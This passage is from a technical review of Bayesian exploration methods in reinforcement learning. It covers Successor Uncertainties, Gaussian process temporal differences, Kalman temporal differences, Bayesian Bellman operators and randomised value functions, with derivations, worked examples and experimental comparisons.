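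The published calculation of how often UP is more uncertain contains two errors. Janz and colleagues multiply the variances of rewards one step later by the weight 1/2 instead of its square, 1/4. They also assume that UP's variance is smallest when the agent has always taken the same action in the next state, but it is largest then and smallest when the agent has tried both actions equally often.

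The conclusion survives. Let $\nu(n) = (1/\theta + n/\beta)^{-1}$ be the variance of a reward after $n$ observations. If the agent has moved UP $n$ times in $s_k$, counting only rewards up to the next state gives

$$\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s_k,\text{UP}) \ge \nu(n) + \tfrac12\,\nu(n/2),$$

and this exceeds the variance of DOWN, $\nu(N-n)$, whenever $n \le 2N/3$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random explorer breaks that condition with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$, which is 0.4% after 100 visits. This bound is weaker than the published one but still exponential.

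The last decision state needs separate treatment because no later rewards follow UP there. But an agent that has visited this state without finding the reward has only moved DOWN in it, so the value of UP is still more uncertain than the value of DOWN.

Proposition 3 guarantees only that each conditional probability is above one half. If each were 0.51, the probability of following the whole path would still fall exponentially with its length. The proposition therefore shows that Successor Uncertainties is not subject to the limit on independent sampling, but it does not show that the method learns quickly.

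### Learning the features

In a large environment nobody supplies the features, so a neural network has to learn them along with everything else. For each stored transition, Janz and colleagues add up three squared errors, where a dagger marks a quantity that they hold fixed during the update:

$$\big\|\hat\psi_t - \hat\phi_t - \gamma \hat\psi_{t+1}^\dagger\big\|^2 + \big(\hat w^\top \hat\phi_t - r_{t+1}\big)^2 + \big(\hat w^\top \hat\psi_t - \gamma (\hat w^\top \hat\psi_{t+1})^\dagger - r_{t+1}\big)^2.$$

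The first term trains the successor features to satisfy their recursion, and the second trains the features to predict rewards. The third is the ordinary Q-learning error, which would be redundant if the network could bring the first two terms to zero. In practice it cannot, and adding the third term improved performance. The network keeps every feature non-negative and scales each feature vector to length 1, which gives the errors similar sizes, so the method needs no weighting factors. It also needs no auxiliary task such as reconstructing the screen, which earlier deep successor-feature agents used.

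For each training transition, the next action in the target is greedy under a fresh draw of $w$. Averaged over many draws, these actions follow the reference policy, which is the mean of the sampled greedy policies.

The mean of the action values comes from the trained weights $\hat w$, while the Bayesian regression supplies only the covariance. Since the features change during training, old feature vectors gradually lose their meaning. Janz and colleagues therefore shrink the influence of old observations by a factor $\zeta$ at each step:

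$$\hat\Sigma_w = \Big(\frac{\zeta^N}{\theta} I + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \zeta^{N-i}\, \hat\phi_i \hat\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The Atari experiments use $\zeta = 1 - 10^{-5}$, so an observation loses half its weight after about 69,000 further observations, and a run lasts 50 million actions. If the agent stops encountering some combination of features, its uncertainty about that combination grows again. Because the prior decays too, this uncertainty can eventually exceed its initial level. This maintains some exploration, but the resulting distribution is no longer strictly a posterior.

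Sparse rewards cause a more basic difficulty. While every reward is zero, $\hat w = 0$ fits the second and third terms perfectly for any features, so only the first term trains the features. That term does not make them distinguish the states that will matter later.

### Trees and chains

Janz and colleagues' tree experiment, in which Bayesian Deep Q-Networks did no better than random actions, also included three other agents. A uniformly random agent needs a median of about 2,800 episodes for $L = 12$ and about 5,700 for $L = 13$. The limit was 5,000 episodes, so random actions are unlikely to succeed on larger trees.

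| Agent | Gradient steps per episode | Result on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 10 | Solves large trees |
| Bootstrapped DQN, extra training | 250 | Approaches Successor Uncertainties |
| Bootstrapped DQN, equal training | 10 | Falls well short of Successor Uncertainties |
| Bayesian Deep Q-Networks | Any setting tried | No better than random |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | Any setting tried | No better than random |

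The Bootstrapped DQN agent is the multi-headed network described earlier, here with ten members. When it was trained as much as Successor Uncertainties, it had fixed random functions added to keep its members different, but the settings chosen for extra training gave those functions zero weight. Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation as Successor Uncertainties to come close to the same performance.

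The experiment is strong evidence for the algorithm but only partial evidence for the explanation in Proposition 3. Until the agent finds a reward, the posterior for $w$ has mean zero, so $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and favour opposite actions, which keeps the reference policy uniform. With one-hot features, the contribution of an unseen reward to the variance of UP then falls by a factor of four with each step back. At the experiment's settings of $\theta = 10^4$ and $\beta = 10^{-3}$, the contribution twelve steps back would be smaller than the variance that a single observation leaves in a local reward. That signal is weak for coordinating a long path, yet Janz and colleagues tuned their agents on a tree of 100 moves.

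The experimental agent used 20 learned, non-negative features for the 200 state-action pairs of that tree, rather than one-hot features. A draw of $w$ that makes rewards look generally positive favours the action that prolongs the episode, which in the binary tree is always UP. This may explain part of the agent's success. If so, a tree in which the correct action sometimes led to the shorter branch would be a harder test.

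Janz and colleagues tested Successor Uncertainties on the grid version of deep-sea exploration with a random action mask, which they call a chain. Learning time grew roughly as $L^{2.5}$, where $L$ is the side length of the grid, compared with roughly $L^3$ for Bootstrapped DQN with added random functions. Doubling $L$ therefore multiplies learning time by about 5.7 for Successor Uncertainties and 8 for Bootstrapped DQN. Both agents avoid exponential growth, which matters more than the difference between the exponents. The Bootstrapped DQN curve comes from the 2018 paper that introduced the problem, not from a new run, and Successor Uncertainties ran out of memory beyond $L = 160$ because the number of states grows as $L^2$.

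### Results on Atari

The Atari experiment covered 49 games, with 200 million frames per game and three seeds. Janz and colleagues chose the settings using six of the games and took the scores of the other agents from earlier publications. Scores in the table are multiples of the human score.

| Agent | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 1.06 | 2.09 | 5.95 | 38 |
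| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.76 | 1.60 | 5.16 | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 0.38 | 1.07 | 4.14 | 25 |
| DQN | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN in 36 games, the uncertainty Bellman equation in 43 and DQN in 42. These results are dated, but the differences between games are still informative. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game that most resembles a long tree, Successor Uncertainties scored zero, while Bootstrapped DQN scored 100 and the uncertainty Bellman equation 499. In Private Eye, another game with rare rewards, it scored 133 and Bootstrapped DQN 1,813. In Venture, it scored 1,422 and Bootstrapped DQN 213.

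Many of the largest gains came in games with frequent rewards, such as Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experiment therefore shows that the method scales to images and learns well from them, but provides little evidence about whether its covariances support deep exploration at that scale. The agent's network also differed from those of its competitors, with an extra output for the features, and no version of the agent without the covariances is available for comparison. Janz and colleagues considered multi-step updates the most promising improvement, since they had used only one-step updates.

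### Certain transitions

Janz and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS, where a reviewer called its name, Successor Uncertainties, a misnomer because the model represents uncertainty about rewards but not about successors. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may therefore underestimate its uncertainty.

The error can stop exploration altogether. Suppose a safe action gives a known reward of 0.4, and a risky action reaches a prize with unknown probability $p$. The agent already knows that the prize is worth 1, and it has tried the risky action once and missed. With a uniform prior on $p$, PSRL now has a 36% chance of sampling a $p$ above 0.4, so it would try the risky action again in about a third of episodes. Successor Uncertainties with exact one-hot successor features instead estimates $p$ as 0 after the single failure. Because every reward involved is known, the agent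 has hardly any uncertainty left that could lead it to try again.

A later test suggests that randomness is a problem for the method. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, ran several agents on deep-sea grids from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 and reported each agent's best result from a search over settings. In the stochastic version, a move goes wrong with probability $1/N$ on an $N \times N$ grid, and the agent cannot recover from it within the episode. Successor Uncertainties suffered what they call a "catastrophic loss of performance" in this version. An agent that always chose the right move would still reach the end of the largest grid in about 36% of episodes, so failed moves alone do not explain the collapse.

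Flennerhag and colleagues attribute it to biased uncertainty. They prove that a network whose only random parameters are $n$ last-layer weights cannot, in general, give means and variances that agree with the Bellman equation in many more than $n$ state-action pairs. For fixed transitions, exact successor features would avoid this problem, because any draw of $w$ would define a set of rewards and their action values. Learned successor features satisfy their recursion only approximately, and random transitions make the features harder to learn. Bootstrapped DQN also did much worse on the stochastic grids, so treating transitions as certain cannot be the whole explanation. Flennerhag and colleagues' own agent did nearly optimally on both versions. It adds an ensemble's disagreement about each observed transition to the reward of a separate exploration policy.

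### Beliefs about where actions lead

The natural repair is to put uncertainty on the successor representation itself. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) does this with a Kalman filter, which updates a normal distribution over hidden quantities after each noisy observation. Here the hidden quantities are all the entries $M(s,s')$ of the successor representation, each the expected number of visits to $s'$ starting from $s$. Each observed transition gives a noisy measurement of the difference between two rows, and the filter maintains the covariance between every pair of entries.

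The Kalman filter was meant to model human learning. In an experiment published in 2017, people learned two sequences of states, 1→3→5 with a reward of \$10 and 2→4→6 with \$1. They then saw only that 3 now led to 6 and 4 to 5. Many partly revised their preference between 1 and 2 without visiting either again. Ordinary temporal-difference learning cannot do this, because it changes only the rows of the successor matrix for states 3 and 4. The Kalman filter also changes the entry for reaching 6 from 1, because that entry has varied together with the entry for reaching 6 from 3.

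Successor Uncertainties lacks this kind of dependence, but representing it requires a very large covariance matrix. With $n$ states, the matrix has $n^2$ rows and $n^2$ columns, which is a trillion entries for 1,000 states. Geerts and colleagues also assumed deterministic transitions and did not test exploration. Later work on the same approach, *AKF-SR* (Malekzadeh and Salimibeni, 2022), added a procedure that adjusts the filter's noise settings during learning.

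Malekzadeh and colleagues moved the uncertainty to a model of single steps. For each action, one Kalman filter estimates the reward weights and another estimates a matrix $F$ that predicts the next feature vector from the current one. Solving a linear system then gives the successor features, so a change in one transition immediately affects the values everywhere.

A comparison between Successor Uncertainties and the new method, which models transitions explicitly, used a navigation task and a combination lock, with 20 runs each. Successor Uncertainties learned both tasks from scratch faster. Its episodes averaged 50.8 steps in the navigation task, against 66.1 for the new method, and 9.3 against 13.3 on the lock. When the barrier in the navigation task moved, Successor Uncertainties kept walking into it, because its successor features changed only next to the barrier. The new method adapted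 to the move faster than it had learned the original task. Both methods coped when only the goal moved.

The faster start is expected because the model has fewer unknowns, and the failure to adapt comes from learning multi-step predictions directly. But neither result tests joint sampling of transitions. Malekzadeh and colleagues' agent explores optimistically, with a bonus equal to the total variance of an action's parameters. That total is the same in every state, so the bonus cannot direct the agent along a particular path.

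*Predictive representations*, a 2024 review, describes Successor Uncertainties as a form of posterior sampling that requires little computation. The review also reports that the size of learned successor features can be used as a proxy for the number of visits to a state. An exploration bonus based on this proxy improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, where Successor Uncertainties had scored zero.

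### Successor features for a whole family of policies

Another line of work replaces the single reference policy with a family of policies $\pi_z$, where $\pi_z$ is approximately the best policy for reward weights $z$. A behaviour foundation model is a network trained, without rewards, on successor features for all of these policies. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with the Bayesian regression on rewards that Successor Uncertainties uses. In the posterior-sampling version, the agent draws reward weights $z$ from the posterior and follows $\pi_z$.

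If the transitions are known and training is perfect, this amounts to PSRL. In the modified tree where DOWN in $s_0$ gives a reward of 0.4, the agent would therefore move UP as often as PSRL does, which an agent with a uniform reference policy cannot do.

Rupf and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated walking and running robots, with four tasks for each. Within five episodes, their main, optimistic version matched the policy inferred from 50,000 labelled states. The posterior-sampling version did noticeably worse on one robot, the cheetah, but needs no search over policies. They also proved that the optimistic version's regret over $n$ episodes grows at most as $d\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, if the successor features are exact and rewards are linear in the features.

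Both versions learned faster when the agent chose a new policy at every step than when it kept one for the whole episode. In the tree, redrawing at every step performs very badly. The difference is probably that the robots receive informative rewards almost continuously, so new data soon replace a bad draw and the agent has little need to keep a plan. The method also relies on the pretraining data for the hardest part of exploration, since these data must already cover the places that a future task might reward.

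Collecting those data is the subject of Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*. Their work is a mirror image of Successor Uncertainties, since the agent is uncertain about where policies lead and has no reward to learn. It uses a forward-backward representation, which approximates the expected discounted visits to $(s',a')$ after $(s,a)$ under $\pi_z$ as

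$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a').$$

The forward part $F$ describes the agent's starting point and policy, and the backward part $B$ describes the destination. For any reward function $r$, summing $r(s',a')\,B(s',a')$ over all state-action pairs gives the $z$ whose policy is optimal, and that policy's action values are $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues represent uncertainty with an ensemble of $K$ forward networks. All of them share one backward network, for a mathematical reason. Rotating $F$ and $B$ together leaves their product unchanged, so two separately trained pairs could agree on every prediction and still have completely different vectors. With $B$ in common, disagreement between the forward networks is meaningful, and it translates into a variance for each action value:

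$$\operatorname{var} Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\big(F_k(s,a,z) - \bar F(s,a,z)\big)^\top z\Big)^2.$$

The agent samples many values of $z$, follows the policy whose value is most uncertain in the current state, and chooses again every 100 steps.

They evaluated it on 15 tasks in five simulated environments, with ten seeds. Its final scores were similar to or better than those of the original forward-backward method, which explores with random policies from the family, and it needed less data in all five environments. The gap was smallest for the cheetah, where random policies already explore well. Choosing a new policy only once per episode gave worse results, mainly in the hopper and maze environments.

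In a maze experiment, uncertainty about $F$ explained only 18% of the variation in uncertainty about action values. But an agent that used uncertainty about $F$ explored about as well as one that used uncertainty about action values, so these results do not show that uncertainty must be about values to be useful.

Each forward network in the ensemble gives a complete set of action values for any task, so drawing one network at random would preserve the dependence between those values. The exploration rule instead uses the ensemble only to compute one variance per policy in the current state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues note that this rule does not account for how data from one policy reduce uncertainty about the others, and they suggest Thompson sampling as an extension.

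## Learning value covariances from observed transitions

Successor Uncertainties derives its covariances from predictions that span many steps, but a covariance can also come from a single observed transition. If an agent moves from one state to another and collects a reward of 2, the first state should be worth about 2 more than the second, leaving aside discounting and chance. The agent may still know neither value, but anything it later learns about one also applies to the other.

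In 2003, Yaakov Engel, Shie Mannor and Ron Meir turned this idea into a Bayesian method called Gaussian process temporal-difference learning (GPTD). They revised its treatment of noise in 2005.

### Rewards as differences between values

A reward is not a noisy measurement of long-term value, but it can be a noisy measurement of the difference between two values. For a fixed policy, GPTD rearranges the Bellman equation into

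$$r_i = V(s_i) - \gamma V(s_{i+1}) + n_i,$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards and $n_i$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put it in their survey, the value function is hidden, but the reward is a closely related quantity that the agent can observe.

The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. A kernel $\kappa(s,s')$ specifies the prior covariance of $V(s)$ and $V(s')$, and the prior mean is zero. After $t$ transitions through the states $s_1, \ldots, s_{t+1}$, the rewards form a vector $r = Hv + n$, where $v$ contains the values of those states and

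$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\gamma & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -\gamma & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 1 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a transition ends the episode, its row contains only the 1, because nothing follows. Let $K$ be the prior covariance matrix of $v$, and let $k(s)$ be the vector of prior covariances between $V(s)$ and the entries of $v$. Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior over the whole value function, with

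$$\mathbb{E}[V(s) \mid r] = k(s)^\top H^\top G^{-1} r,$$

$$\operatorname{cov}\big(V(s), V(s') \mid r\big) = \kappa(s,s') - k(s)^\top H^\top G^{-1} H\, k(s'), \qquad G = HKH^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

The rewards appear only in the mean. The covariance depends on which transitions the agent has observed, so the agent can learn it before finding any reward. The same equations work for action values if state-action pairs replace states.

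With a finite set of features, $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top\theta$, the method becomes a linear regression. If each weight has prior variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the posterior covariance of the weights is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad h_i = \phi(s_i) - \gamma\,\phi(s_{i+1}).$$

Bayesian Deep Q-Networks use the features of the current state where GPTD uses $h_i$, so their covariance matrix lacks the term $-\gamma\,\phi(s_{i+1})$, which links successive states.

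### One transition between two states

The smallest example has two states, no discounting, and values $V_1$ and $V_2$ that start out independent with variance 1. The agent moves from the first state to the second and observes a reward with noise variance 0.1. Here $h = (1, -1)^\top$, and the posterior covariance is

$$I - \frac{hh^\top}{h^\top h + 0.1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.524 & 0.476 \\ 0.476 & 0.524 \end{pmatrix}.$$

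Each variance has fallen by about half, and the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.91. The agent now has a fairly precise estimate of the difference $V_1 - V_2$, with variance 0.095, but it has learned nothing about the sum $V_1 + V_2$, whose variance is still 2.

An agent that models the values as independent can approximate this posterior by keeping the two marginals and dropping the covariance, or by using the standard mean-field approximation. The mean-field approximation picks the independent distribution $q$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$ from the true posterior $p$. For a normal posterior, the mean-field variances are the reciprocals of the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. Both entries are 11 here, so each variance is 1/11.

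| Belief | Variance of each value | Variance of $V_1 - V_2$ | Variance of $V_1 + V_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint posterior | 0.524 | 0.095 | 2.000 |
| Factorised, marginals kept | 0.524 | 1.048 | 1.048 |
| Factorised, mean-field | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Keeping the marginals but dropping the covariance makes the variance of the difference 11 times too large. An agent that samples from this belief will often draw two values that contradict the transition it has just observed. The mean-field approximation gives each value the variance it would have if the agent already knew the other. This makes the variance of the sum 11 times too small, so the agent becomes confident about both values although it has no information about their common level.

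Both errors grow with more data. After 100 such transitions, the variance of the difference is about 1,000 times too large if the agent keeps the marginals, and each mean-field variance is about 500 times too small.

The covariance also affects learning. Suppose the first reward was 0, and the agent then leaves the second state, receiving a reward of 1 with the same noise variance and ending the episode. Under the joint posterior, the mean of $V_2$ rises to 0.84 and the mean of $V_1$ rises to 0.76, although the agent has not returned to the first state. If the agent had discarded the covariance after the first transition, the mean of $V_1$ would have stayed at 0.

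### Random transitions

The model treats each reward as the difference between the values of two particular states, but the Bellman equation averages over possible next states. If transitions are random, the noise $n_i$ includes that randomness. Geist and Pietquin (2014) proved in *Kalman Temporal Differences* that treating this noise as independent from step to step ("white") biases the estimates.

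A state with value $V$ that leads equally often to states with values $A$ and $B$ shows why. With zero rewards and no discounting, the average squared error that the regression minimises is

$$\tfrac12 (V-A)^2 + \tfrac12 (V-B)^2 = \Big(V - \frac{A+B}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{(A-B)^2}{4}.$$

The Bellman equation requires only the first term on the right. The second term moves $A$ and $B$ closer together without justification.

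A random policy causes the same trouble when the model describes action values. In the running example, suppose the agent moves UP, UP and then DOWN, and the noise variance is tiny. The second transition then ties the value of UP in $s_2$ to the value of DOWN in $s_4$, which is zero. The agent becomes almost certain that UP in $s_2$ has value zero, but its value is $x/2$ and $x$ is still unknown.

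Since the agent knows its own policy, it can average over the next action instead of using the one it happened to take:

$$h = \phi(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\phi(s',a').$$

Suppose the six action values are initially independent with variance 1, and the agent has tried every action except UP in $s_4$. If noise is negligible, the three UP values must then be $x$, $x/2$ and $x/4$ for some unknown $x$. Their posterior covariance is the matrix of the running example, with $v = 16/21$. The dependence that lets a single draw favour UP at every step of the path has therefore been learned from transitions alone.

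Averaging over next states would require a model of the environment, which GPTD is meant to avoid. Engel and colleagues' 2005 revision changes the noise instead. Write the return from a state as its value plus a random deviation $\Delta V(s)$. Substituting this into the recursion for returns gives

$$n_i = \Delta V(s_i) - \gamma\,\Delta V(s_{i+1}).$$

If the deviations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise covariance is $\sigma^2 HH^\top$ instead of $\sigma^2 I$, because successive noise terms share a deviation and are therefore correlated ("coloured"). In a 13-state chain with random transitions, Geist and Pietquin confirmed that modelling the noise as coloured removed the bias.

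However, coloured noise can also remove the covariances. Geist and Pietquin showed that the coloured-noise estimate is an ordinary regression of each state's value on the total reward the agent collected after visiting it. For completed episodes, each return is then a noisy measurement of a single value, so values that were independent under the prior stay independent, and any remaining dependence has to come from the kernel. In the two-state example, once the agent has observed both rewards, the correlation between $V_1$ and $V_2$ is 0.66 with white noise and zero with coloured noise.

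This follows from the assumption of independent deviations, which Geist and Pietquin call "really strong". The return from one state includes the return from the next, so their deviations are usually correlated. White noise suits environments with deterministic transitions, where it gives useful covariances. With random transitions, either the values are biased or the covariances are missing.

### Kalman temporal differences

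A Kalman filter can update the same posterior one transition at a time. In Kalman temporal differences (KTD), the hidden quantities are the $p$ weights $\theta$, with covariance matrix $P$. For linear features, each transition changes them as follows:

$$g = \frac{Ph}{h^\top P h + \sigma^2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + g\,(r - h^\top\theta), \qquad P \leftarrow P - g\,h^\top P.$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error of ordinary reinforcement learning, and $g$ acts as a separate learning rate for each weight. If the weights are constant over time, this is GPTD with a fixed set of features. KTD can also let the weights drift by adding a little variance to $P$ before each update. When Geist and Pietquin multiplied all rewards in the 13-state chain by ten halfway through, KTD adapted but GPTD did not.

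KTD also addresses a larger limitation of GPTD, which can only evaluate a given policy. The Bellman equation for optimal values contains a maximum over next actions, so the reward is not a linear function of the unknown values and GPTD's formulas for the posterior no longer apply. Geist and Pietquin use the unscented transform, which represents the current belief by $2p+1$ carefully chosen weight vectors. The algorithm computes the predicted reward, including the maximum, for each vector and estimates the means and covariances it needs from the results.

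This version, KTD-Q, learns optimal values directly but assumes deterministic transitions. Coloured noise cannot extend it to random transitions, because each update would then depend on earlier errors, and those errors reflect exploratory actions that the optimal policy might not take.

Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026), in *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to nonlinear models and non-Gaussian beliefs, which they represent with samples or polynomials. They test it on a mass-spring-damper system and on heat flow in a closed cavity.

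Another way to improve a policy is to alternate between evaluating it and adjusting it. *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016), which extends conference papers from 2006 and 2007, uses GPTD to evaluate a policy with adjustable parameters. With a suitable kernel, the joint posterior over action values gives the mean and covariance of the policy gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises expected reward fastest. The value covariances are then used to measure how reliable the next improvement is, rather than to draw a Q-function for exploration.

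### Cost and the choice of kernel

Lu and Giannakis (2021) state in *Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* that exact GPTD requires order $t^3$ computation and order $t^2$ memory after $t$ transitions. After 10,000 transitions, the matrix $K$ has 100 million entries.

Engel and colleagues reduce the computation and memory required by keeping only a small dictionary of representative states, which loses some information. Lu and Giannakis instead approximate the kernel with sines and cosines of $D$ randomly chosen frequencies, which turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with $2D$ features. With $D = 100$, the agent stores a 200 × 200 matrix however long it runs. KTD similarly requires computation of order $p^2$ per transition for $p$ weights. A neural network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so deep-learning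 methods have to approximate the joint posterior.

The kernel determines how the agent generalises. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, gives nearby states similar values, which is wrong if a wall separates them. Lu and Giannakis run several kernels at once and adjust their weights as rewards arrive. They also prove that their single-kernel method's prediction errors stay close to those of the best fixed value function in hindsight, even if an adversary picks the states and rewards. This guarantee applies only to the estimated values, not to their covariances.

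### Using the uncertainty to explore

Engel and colleagues left exploration to future work. Geist and Pietquin tested it on a simulated pendulum that an agent keeps upright by pushing a cart. During training, their agent chose each action with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of that action's value. Averaged over 100 trials, the learned policy balanced the pendulum for about 1,500 steps after 25 episodes, compared with about 50 episodes when training actions were uniformly random.

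This rule uses only the variance of each action value, so the experiment does not test the covariances. *MM-KTD* (2020), which runs several Kalman filters together, describes a rule that uses the whole covariance matrix by choosing the actions that most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It also reports that such policies need more data than expected because they are partly random.

In *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process*, Fan, Chen and Wang (2018) combined GPTD with posterior sampling. Their agent cannot draw a whole function over a continuous state space, so it draws values only in the states it reaches. Under the published rule, it samples the action values in each new state from the joint posterior, conditioned on the values it drew earlier in the episode for the actions it took. Conditioning on every earlier draw, including those for rejected actions,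 would be equivalent to drawing one complete Q-function at the start of the episode. Because the rule leaves out the rejected actions, the agent can draw a new value for one of them when it reaches a similar state.

On CartPole, another balancing task, the agent clearly outperformed GPTD and a deep Q-network, both of which explored with occasional random actions. Each method had five runs, with episodes of up to 200 steps. The agent learned even faster after pretraining on five successful and five failed demonstrations. This mix worked better than ten successful demonstrations because the failures covered states that a successful run never visits.

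CartPole rewards every step on which the pole stays up, so it is a weak test of long-term planning. The agent also had few covariances to use, because Fan and colleagues chose a kernel that makes the values of different actions independent, and their coloured noise does not link those values either when episodes are completed. In the binary tree, such an agent could not link the values of UP in successive states if the two actions had different labels.

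They also claim a regret bound of order $\sqrt{HT}$ for deterministic environments, where $T$ is the total number of steps and $H$ the length of an episode, but the proof fails. It assumes that the value of the best policy in a sampled environment equals, on average, the value of that same policy in the true environment. The analysis of PSRL shows that the average difference between these two values is the expected regret, which is usually positive. For example, suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth $x$, with a standard normal belief about $x$. The best action in the sampled environment has a sampled value equal to the larger of 0 and the sampled $x$, which averages 0.40, but the true value of that action averages 0.

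### Beliefs about values or about Bellman operators

GPTD treats the values of both states in a transition as unknown. Most deep-learning methods instead use bootstrapped targets, which treat the current estimate of the next state's value as given. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that Bayesian methods that use such targets do not infer a posterior over values.

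Their argument concerns what the targets measure. Let $\hat Q_\omega$ be the current estimate, a network with weights $\omega$. Each target is

$$b_i = r_i + \gamma\,\hat Q_\omega(s_i', a_i').$$

Bayesian regression needs noisy measurements of the quantity of interest, and these methods treat $b_i$ as a measurement of $Q^\pi(s_i,a_i)$. But averaging $b_i$ over next states and actions gives

$$\mathcal{B}[\hat Q_\omega](s_i,a_i),$$

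where $\mathcal{B}$ is the Bellman operator, which turns any Q-function into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The regression therefore yields a belief about the result of applying the operator once to a particular estimate. The two quantities agree only if $\hat Q_\omega$ is already correct, and changing $\omega$ changes the data.

In the two-state example, a bootstrapped method replaces $V_2$ with a fixed estimate, so one transition reduces the variance of $V_1$ from 1 to 1/11, or about 0.091. This equals the mean-field variance because both calculations treat $V_2$ as known. After 100 transitions the bootstrapped variance is 0.001, but the variance of $V_1$ under the joint posterior is still 0.5 because the agent has no information about what follows the second state. A small variance from a bootstrapped regression means that the agent can predict its next target well, but its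 value estimate may still be far off.

Fellows and colleagues list GPTD among the approaches they criticise, but this part of the argument does not apply to it. GPTD and KTD treat the reward as the observation and the next value as uncertain. Geist and Pietquin had already drawn this distinction when they compared KTD with a Kalman filter by Choi and Van Roy, which fits the current value to a bootstrapped target. The covariances in GPTD and KTD are valid posterior covariances for the values of a fixed policy only if the prior and the noise model are right, and the noise model is usually wrong when transitions are random.

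For bootstrapped methods, Fellows and colleagues propose accepting that the posterior is about the operator $\mathcal{B}$ and searching for an $\omega$ such that the estimate $\hat Q_\omega$ equals the posterior mean of $\mathcal{B}[\hat Q_\omega]$. They prove that, with unlimited data, both the exact posterior and the approximation they use in practice concentrate on the true operator, or on the closest one the model can represent. This result supports the values that the agent eventually learns, but it gives little assurance that the covariances are right while data are scarce, which is when exploration depends on them.

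They tested the idea on two control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and swinging a pole upright. Both penalise large actions and give a reward only after hundreds of well-chosen steps. The agent trains an ensemble of value networks, each with its own slowly changing copy that supplies its targets, and follows the policy of one randomly chosen member at a time. It solved both tasks with all five random seeds. A variant without the separate copies, which corresponds to the usual posterior over Q-functions, failed on both.

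Fellows and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling from the right posterior is essential. But slowly changing targets also stabilise training in methods that have no posterior, and the failed variant's uncertainty estimates were unstable. The experiment therefore does not show whether a better posterior or steadier training made the difference.

*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to the Bellman operator for optimal values, using a Q-function that takes the agent's whole history as input. If this function satisfies the Bellman equation averaged over the agent's beliefs, an agent that follows it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior. The agent does not need to sample a Q-function, because the value of each action already includes the benefit of what the agent would learn from it.

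## Sampling whole value functions by adding noise and training ensembles

An agent can sample a complete Q-function without storing any covariances. It adds random noise to its reward estimates, solves for the best policy as if the noisy rewards were real, and follows that policy for an episode. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) called this method randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. Deep-learning agents usually replace the fresh noise with an ensemble, a set of value networks trained in parallel on differently perturbed data.

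### Noisy rewards and one episode of action

Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, gives the simplest version, for a table of states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Estimate the mean reward $\hat r_h(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ at each step $h$ from past averages.
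2. Draw a separate noise term $w_h(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and step, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\beta/(n+1)$, where $n$ counts how often the agent has tried that action there.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find optimal values for the noisy rewards:

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + w_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q_{h+1}(s',a').$$

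4. Choose the action with the highest $\tilde Q_h$ at every step until the episode ends.

The parameter $\beta$ sets the overall amount of noise. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) relates RLSVI to UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus to each estimate, whereas RLSVI adds noise.

The name comes from an equivalent procedure that also works with features and neural networks. Suppose an unknown number $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\beta$, and the agent has $n$ measurements $y_i$ with noise of the same variance. It adds fresh noise $w_i$ to each measurement, draws $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and finds the least-squares fit to all of them:

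$$\arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{i=1}^n (\theta - y_i - w_i)^2 + (\theta - \tilde\theta)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i + w_i) + \tilde\theta\Big).$$

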